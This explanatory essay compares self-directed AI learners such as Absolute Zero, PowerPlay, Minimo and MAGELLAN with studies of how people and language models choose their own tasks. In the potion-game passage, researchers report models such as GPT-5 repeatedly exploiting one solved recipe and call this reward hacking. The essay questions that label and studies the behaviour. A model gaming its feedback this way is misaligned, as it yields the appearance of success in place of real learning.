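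Neither system needs an outside payoff, meaning a reward for success at something other than the self-written tasks. Benchmark scores don't enter either reward. The designers want better scores, but Colas and colleagues treat performance on later tasks as a way to evaluate an autotelic agent, not as the agent's own goal. *CompassPlay* does use an outside payoff in its coding experiments, because the proposer's reward depends on a fixed set of outside problems with known solutions.

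### PowerPlay and the simplest unsolved task

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a framework that meets all five conditions on paper. It searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time, and accepts the pair only if it can demonstrate three things:

- The old solver cannot do the new task.
- The changed solver can do it.
- The changed solver can still do every task accepted so far.

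Suppose the solver can add two-digit numbers. The search might find the task of adding 104 and 237, together with a change that lets the solver handle a third digit. If the changed solver can also add every other pair of three-digit numbers, none of those sums can become a new task. Schmidhuber calls such tasks boring and compares them to the games that infants invent and drop as soon as they know the solution. A new task can also be to solve an old one with less time or memory.

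The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check. In one version, it repeatedly doubles its time limit, and each extra bit of length halves a candidate program's share of that time. A short program that invents an easy task, adapts the solver and checks the result will usually succeed before a longer one. The framework therefore tends to add the simplest task that the solver can't yet do, whereas Absolute Zero's reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right.

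PowerPlay demonstrates progress on a task before accepting it, so it doesn't need to predict progress. This rules out tasks like predicting a random coin flip, since no change to the solver would make it succeed reliably, but it still allows tasks that teach arbitrary facts. For example, if the solver doesn't yet answer "7391" to the word "blue", learning to do so is a valid new task, and storing one entry will solve it.

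Schmidhuber considers whether the system could keep adding such trivial tasks forever, each using its own unused part of the solver. He argues that it can't, because storage eventually runs out and the solver then has to reuse code across tasks. He expects reuse to begin earlier in many cases, because a solution that builds on existing code is often easier to find.

The guarantee against forgetting would take a lot of computation to maintain for a language model. PowerPlay can save time by tracking which parts of the solver each task depends on, and retesting only the tasks that a change could affect. An ordinary training update changes weights throughout a language model, so it could affect any earlier task, and all of them would need retesting.

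### Minimo and mathematics from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematics as a game with intrinsic rewards. Unlike the rules of chess, which determine who has won, the rules of mathematics determine only whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians have to decide for themselves which statements are worth proving.

Their system, Minimo, begins with a small set of axioms and a language model with random weights, not trained on any human mathematics. The model proposes statements, called conjectures, and guides the search for their proofs. As the model writes a conjecture, the system allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Every conjecture is therefore well-formed, but it may be false, like 2 + 1 = 0.

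Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how likely the current model was to produce its proof. In each batch, it labels the least likely tenth of the proofs hard and the most likely half trivial. It trains the model to write conjectures of a requested difficulty, then requests hard ones. A proof that was once hard may become trivial as the model improves, so what counts as hard changes during training. But because the labels are relative to the batch, a tenth of the theorems count as hard even if the model can prove all of them easily.

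At first, only 10% to 20% of the conjectures in a batch lead to proofs. Minimo also uses the failed attempts, by collecting any other statements that the search proved. A failed attempt at 2 + 1 = 0 may contain a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a new example of a true statement. Without this step, the system drifted toward easy conjectures.

During training, the proofs that Minimo found for its own conjectures about groups grew from an average of 2.67 steps to 5. It also proved more theorems from a logic textbook and an online game about natural numbers, although it never trained on either. These tests were small, with 35 theorems from the textbook and 10 from the game.

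The conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last iteration was:

if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²)))

Here *e* is the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, so both sides reduce to *e*. The proof takes nine steps, but the statement has no more content than *e* = *e*. Bailey and colleagues' proposer later used "or" clauses to make its theorems harder in a similar way.

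Poesia and colleagues attribute the problem to Minimo's fixed library. Mathematicians can state deep theorems briefly because they name new concepts and reuse earlier results, but Minimo has to start every proof from the axioms. Minimo searches for difficult statements, and Poesia and colleagues don't present its difficulty score as a measure of interest. They leave measures of usefulness and interestingness to future work.

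### How MAGELLAN predicts its own progress

A language-model agent that selects goals by learning progress has to estimate how good it is at each one. Testing it regularly on every goal takes too long when there are thousands. Relying on past attempts is faster, but they provide no information about goals the agent has never tried. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to predict its own success.

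The predictor reads a goal in plain English and estimates the probability that the agent will achieve it. It learns from the results of recent attempts. Because the predictor is itself a language model, a result on one goal also changes its estimates for goals with similar meanings. MAGELLAN keeps older copies of the predictor, and estimates progress as

|estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

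Suppose the estimate for one goal has risen from 0.35 to 0.60, while the estimates for two others have not changed, staying at 0.98 for the second goal and 0.01 for the third, which is impossible. The progress values are 0.25, 0 and 0, so MAGELLAN practises the first goal. As in *OMNI*, a fall in success counts as much as a rise. The agent picks goals at random all the time at the beginning of training and a fifth of the time later on. Without these random picks, it could never detect progress on a goal it had ignored.

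Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and combines them to grow plants and animals. Whether a goal is possible depends on the objects present. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because it needs water to obtain plants first. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and only about 25 (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

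Within 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach a 90% success rate in every category without help from experts. An agent choosing goals at random would have tried each one about 20 times, and most of its attempts would have been on impossible goals. A method that estimated progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals.

A method that used expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals in a single group out of five, so choosing a group at random gave an impossible goal a fifth of the time, compared with four fifths when MAGELLAN chose at random.

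The predictor also worked on goals the agent had never practised. Its estimates differed from the actual success rates by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the method that treated each goal separately and 0.09 for the one with expert groups. The predictor was least accurate for new carnivore goals, with an average error of 0.30.

These results show that generalising between goals greatly reduces the work needed to estimate learning progress. They are weaker evidence that progress is a better guide than difficulty for choosing goals, because the main comparison doesn't include an agent that chooses goals with a medium success rate. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so it has no goals like the coin flip, where the two criteria differ most. The agent had only 248 million parameters.

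MAGELLAN doesn't write goals, but its predictor could supply an estimate of learning progress on newly written programs, which Absolute Zero lacks. A new program has no history of attempts from which to calculate progress, but the predictor could generalise from similar programs. Gaven and colleagues mention goals involving code as a promising use.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Invents its goals | Chooses by progress | Pursues them itself | Loses interest when progress stops | Needs no outside payoff |
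|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | yes, in three formats | no | yes, in a separate role | only if the solver always succeeds or always fails | yes |
| R-Zero | yes, in mathematics | no | only if both models count as one agent | only if the answers all agree | yes |
| PowerPlay | yes | yes, after demonstrating it | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimo | yes, from axioms | no, by difficulty | yes | partly, since some theorems always count as hard | yes |
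| MAGELLAN | no | yes, estimated from recent progress | yes | yes, apart from random choices | yes |
| SOAR | yes | yes, measured on other problems | only if both models count as one agent | yes | no |

None of the systems that use language models passes every test. MAGELLAN is the best at choosing goals, but it is the only one that can't invent them. SOAR's proposer invents questions and is rewarded when they help the solver make progress on hard problems, but people chose those problems.

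SOAR's two results are connected because progress has to be measured on some set of tasks. A system that measures progress only on its own tasks can make progress endlessly by learning arbitrary facts, as PowerPlay could with "blue" and "7391". Measuring progress on outside problems prevents this, but the proposer then works toward somebody else's goal. MAGELLAN avoids this difficulty only because its designers had already written a list of goals and a way to check them.

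### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for the analogy is the range of goals that a proposer can write. When Colas and colleagues wrote their survey, most autotelic agents chose from a predefined set of goals or from outcomes like those they had already experienced. The survey lists imagining creative goals as an open challenge, and mentions one agent that began to do this by recombining parts of sentences. A language model that writes Python programs has far more freedom. The reward also changes with the solver's ability without anyone adjusting it.

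The designers' instructions don't rule out autonomy either. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) defines an autotelic agent as one that sets its own goals and learns to achieve them from its own learning signals, but allows a teacher to influence which goals it considers, as adults do when they guide a child's play. The instruction in Absolute Zero to write a program that would suit an IQ test is a mild influence of this kind.

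The critic can answer that the designers fixed the reward as well. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, observe that in typical reinforcement learning, a designer specifies in advance both the reward and how the agent represents its situation. For living agents, both depend on what the agent is trying to do at the time. Someone who wants to cross a road looks for the pedestrian signal, while someone who wants a taxi looks for a free one. Absolute Zero's proposer can't change what it values in this way, because it is rewarded for difficulty throughout training.

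A common reply is that people didn't choose their own rewards either. Evolution gave them hunger, pain and curiosity, so if an outside origin disqualified a motive, it would disqualify human curiosity too. Colas and colleagues make a related point, that the human drive to discover skills came from a process that maximised reproductive success, although that drive doesn't aim at any particular future task.

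This is a good reply to the objection about where the reward came from, but it doesn't make the two rewards alike. People have many competing motives, so a person who loses interest in a puzzle can eat, sleep or take up something else. The proposer has one reward and one activity, and the training program controls when it stops.

The narrow task format is less of a problem than it may seem. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan argue that curiosity alone isn't enough for open-ended exploration in the real world, because there is too much to explore and some of it can't be learned. They want to combine curiosity with other constraints, including the learner's body, its stages of development and guidance from other people. Limiting the proposer to three kinds of programming task is a more severe constraint, but it differs only in degree. A wider format wouldn't guarantee open-ended learning either. According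 to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Absolute Zero's reasoning remained within the limits of its base model.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward difficulty instead of progress. This is a more serious objection because it changes which tasks the system prefers. Experiments suggest that people do track their progress when choosing what to learn. Designers could reward progress and still have the system write its own tasks, so the objection applies to the two systems as they stand, not to the idea of an autotelic proposer.

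The form of a reward can't show that a proposer feels interest. Csikszentmihalyi's climbers and painters enjoyed what they were doing, and Silvia's theory treats interest as an emotion. The proposer's reward is a number that the training program calculates after the proposer has finished writing and uses to adjust the weights, and the proposer never reads it. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), which looked for signs of play in agents without an assigned task, also leaves open whether the agents experience anything like fun. A reward for medium difficulty can steer an ordinary puzzle generator, as it did in Faro and colleagues' experiments, and hardly anyone would think that the generator is interested in puzzles.

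## What people and models do when they choose their own tasks

People's choice of what to practise depends on both their success rate and their recent improvement. Those who mainly seek out low success rates tend to end up on tasks with nothing to learn, and Absolute Zero's reward would steer a proposer toward such tasks too. Language models that choose without such a reward behave differently. In one experiment, several kept repeating a task they had already solved. In a richer setting, others invented new activities for 30 hours.

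### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) showed online participants four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a participant saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned at once whether the guess was right. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants had 250 turns in which they chose the family themselves. Everyone earned one dollar, however well they guessed.

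In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. The second family added a feature that didn't affect the food, and in the third, two features together determined it. In the fourth, which is equivalent to a program that returns a coin flip, the computer picked the food at random each time, so nobody could expect to be right more than half the time.

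Ten and colleagues told 196 of the 382 participants in the analysis to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no aim. The table shows how each group divided its free turns:

| Family | Told to learn | No aim given |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
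| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people trying to learn spent the most time on the random family, which had nothing to learn. The instruction may partly explain this, because it implied that all four families could be learned, and the test covered all four. But the people without an aim didn't avoid the random family either, and chose it about as often as expected by chance.

The instruction did help with the rest. Of the people told to learn, 88 mastered all three rules, compared with 52 of the others. Mastery meant 13 correct guesses in 15 turns.

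### Success rate against progress

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a simple model to each participant. It gives every family the value

*a* × success rate + *b* × progress

and predicts that a person will usually choose families with a high value. The success rate covers the last 15 turns with the family. Progress is the difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those turns, and a fall counts as much as a rise. The weights *a* and *b* vary from person to person.

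After a penalty for the extra weight, the model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. It still left a lot unexplained, since the fit statistics imply that it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The better fit shows that progress influenced most people's choices, but it doesn't show that most people sought progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other. Individuals varied so much that neither average is clearly different from zero, so many participants must have moved away from families where their success was changing. People told to learn leaned toward hard families, with an average weight on success rate of −0.23, while the others leaned toward easy ones, with an average of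 0.26.

Ten and colleagues then compared people who mostly sought low success rates with people who mostly sought progress. After about 80 turns, those seeking low success rates increasingly left the hardest learnable family for the random one, while those seeking progress did not. Of those seeking progress, 64% mastered all three rules, compared with 35% of those seeking low success rates. This difference in learning is better evidence than the difference in time spent on each family, which is partly circular because the researchers sorted people by the same choices they then compared.

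A learnability reward gives a proposer reason to choose tasks as the people who sought low success rates did. Suppose someone has just mastered the hardest rule, with 13 correct guesses out of 15. At that success rate, Absolute Zero's expected reward would be 0.13 for another such task and 0.50 for a task from the random family.

Progress, at least as Ten and colleagues measured it, only partly protects against choosing unlearnable tasks. With only 15 turns, luck alone produces an average change of about 0.14 on the random family. Someone who works out a rule halfway through has a change of about 0.29, so the learnable family stands out. But a family the person has already mastered has a change of zero, so once all three rules are familiar, the random family has the highest measured progress.

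In other experiments, people also favored activities that offered learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it, and chose the next one for its expected progress and its novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding, and the children too preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress.

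### Progress before the first success

A person trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last attempt. Their success rate and measured progress stay at zero until then, even though each failure rules out a combination. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people consider this hidden progress when choosing goals.

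They had 175 students play a game about brewing potions. On each turn a student chose one of six potions, then picked ingredients in order, and a flask either filled or stayed empty. Four of the potions needed two ingredients and the other two needed four. With four ingredients to choose from, a two-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24. For an unsolved potion, the share of recipes left to try is

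1 − recipes tried / recipes possible

After six different failures on a two-ingredient potion, this share is a half, although the success rate hasn't changed. A model that combined the success rate with this measure best described an estimated 63% of the students, compared with 12% for a model with ordinary learning progress. On average, the students favoured potions that they rarely got right but had nearly worked out.

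Absolute Zero's reward misses this kind of progress, because it stays at zero until the solver first succeeds.

### The same potions for language models

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a text version of the potion game and ran each one 50 times. One model, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. Every prompt listed the results of earlier turns, so a model could learn within a run without any change to its weights.

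After some practice, people and models had 144 turns on which to choose freely. A surprise test on all the potions followed. The table includes the entropy of the choices, a measure of variety that is 0 if the player always picks the same potion and 1.79 if all six are equally common:

| Player | Repeated the last potion | Entropy | Correct when choosing | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
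| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed the same potion for the rest of the run. Its median test score was 17%, the score of a player who knows one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was equally repetitive, but it kept choosing the first potion on the list, and in at least half of its runs it almost never got the recipe right. When the same puzzle was about acrobatic moves, Claude's success rate rose to 45%, although it still repeated its last choice 96% of the time.

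Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and did better than them on the test, but its runs varied much less than the students did. Many students also worked through possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, and no model did this to the same extent.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's rate of choosing the same potion again to 98% but lowered Gemini's to 30%, as Gemini rehearsed all six potions. Telling GPT-5 to act as a student in a psychology study made little difference. The text format doesn't fully explain the repetition either, because GPT-5.4 repeated its last choice 84% of the time when it played the students' version through a web browser.

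Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt introduces a game "where you create potions", and a player who fills the flask every time is doing that. But the students had no incentive to learn every recipe either, and most of them still tried. Only eight stuck to a few potions they had already mastered.

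GPT-5 tends to do the opposite of what a learnability reward encourages. If a trained proposer proposes tasks of medium difficulty, we can't assume that the underlying model would have done so without that training. But the five models date from 2025, and picking from a menu of six differs from writing a new program. Gemini's results also show that repetition isn't common to all language models.

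In a second game, Molinaro and colleagues studied when players give up a goal. A player fills a net with one kind of sea animal and loses the catch by switching to another. People held on to their first choice longer than they should have, and Gemini and Qwen did so to a similar degree. Claude gave up a goal in only 10 of 40 runs, while Centaur switched too readily.

### Thirty hours on an island

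The potion game has only six goals, and people chose them in advance. Cloos and colleagues let agents make up their own goals. Each agent, called Eko, was a coding assistant with a simulated body and text files for memory. Thirteen of them ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and each spent 30 hours on an island with hills of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent read the positions of objects as text and could walk, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them.

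The agents on the island had no task or score. Each run began with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's conversation and put the objects back, so only the files carried over.

The agents stacked towers, climbed, ran experiments and laid out patterns on the ground. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. Another drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive hours. At the start of an hour, it would look through its list of earlier figures and choose something not on it, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

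Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play in this behaviour:

- **The agents made up unnecessary rules.** One set out to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground.
- **They returned to activities in altered forms.** A game of throwing and catching one cube grew over many hours into juggling.
- **They used make-believe.** One agent laid out a clock face and stood on it as the hour hand.
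- **They pursued goals but held them lightly.** After celebrating a juggling record, an agent checked its data, found that the cubes had never really left its grasp, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

An observer can check these signs, and the last example is hard to explain as an attempt to look successful. The comparison between models is weaker evidence. A language model judge scored Opus 4.7 about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, but it added up scores over episodes, so an agent could score higher just by being more active.

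### How much came from the prompt

The main runs included a file describing the agent as "naturally curious" and "bored easily". Because these instructions alone could make an agent look curious, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This is useful evidence, but some encouragement remained. The memory files still came with instructions for recording techniques and noting what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, which comes close to suggesting experiments. The agent also seems to have still received the message to keep doing whatever it wanted.

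The curious personality wasn't enough by itself either. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full description but did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more time resting or tidying their files. The model therefore seems to matter more than the description. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) also found that when agents were told to do what they wanted, their tendencies differed between models and stayed stable across runs.

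The agents needed a lot of prompting to stay active, and they often ended their turn and waited for a message. In trials without the hourly reset, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. People absorbed in a hobby don't usually need reminders to continue, so this is evidence against reading the 30 hours as sustained interest. The agents may also have needed prompting because coding assistants normally stop and wait for a user.

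### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues next gave the 13 agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 copies that had never seen the island:

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five cubes high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
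| Build the tallest tower | similar scores | similar scores |

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the advantage had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers deleted individual pieces of knowledge from them. The island starts with enough cubes for two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard produces more. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Another agent had discovered that a cube flies much higher if the thrower jumps first, which the designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a cube on the highest point.

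Some of the notes were wrong. One agent had written that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Each of these tests covers one agent, chosen for what its files contained, with five runs before and after the deletion. The tests are good evidence that the notes caused the differences, but they don't show how often notes help or harm.

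The comparison also doesn't show that play is a good way to learn. The inexperienced agents had spent no time on the island, so 30 hours of any activity there might have helped. A fairer baseline would be an agent that had spent the same time practising tasks from a list, or tasks of medium difficulty.

### Choosing with and without a reward

A trained proposer and an Eko agent both produce their own tasks, but only the proposer gets a reward for its choices. Eko's choices came from the model's earlier training, the prompt and its own notes, and only the notes changed during a run.

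Eko's behaviour is therefore closer to the everyday idea of doing something for its own sake. But without a reward, nothing steers an agent toward activities it can learn from. The agent that drew figures for 25 hours had early on recorded as verified that jumping lifted it only two centimetres, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a raised platform, although the other twelve agents recorded a way to jump onto them. Absolute Zero's reward might not have helped either, because the agent had never managed a climb.

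Behaviour can show that a preference persists without payment, survives a change of prompt or follows progress, but not whether the agent feels any interest. Researchers can at least ask people about their interest, and Ten and colleagues found that participants reported more interest in the families on which they had spent more time.

A language model's own account is much weaker evidence, because the model has learned from human descriptions of enthusiasm. Eko's personality file also suggested a swear word for impressive moments. An agent used that word to celebrate when it thought it had juggled some cubes, then found out that the cubes hadn't been in the air.

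None of these experiments tests a trained proposer after its reward is removed. The closest evidence is from SOAR, where questions from proposers that had finished training helped new solvers, so the effects of training do outlast the reward. But those proposers were still answering the same request for questions. With fixed weights and no information about the new solvers, they also couldn't have adjusted the difficulty as the solvers improved.

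A version of the monster experiment would be more informative. Researchers could offer a proposer four kinds of program, one with random output, show it the solver's recent results on each, and let it choose which kind to write next without any reward. They could then compare its choices with those of the same model before proposer training. If training had taught it to follow the solve rate, it would move toward the random programs as the solver mastered the others. If it had learned to look for the solver's progress, it would abandon the random programs. If it chose exactly as it did before training, the reward would have changed only how it writes programs when asked.
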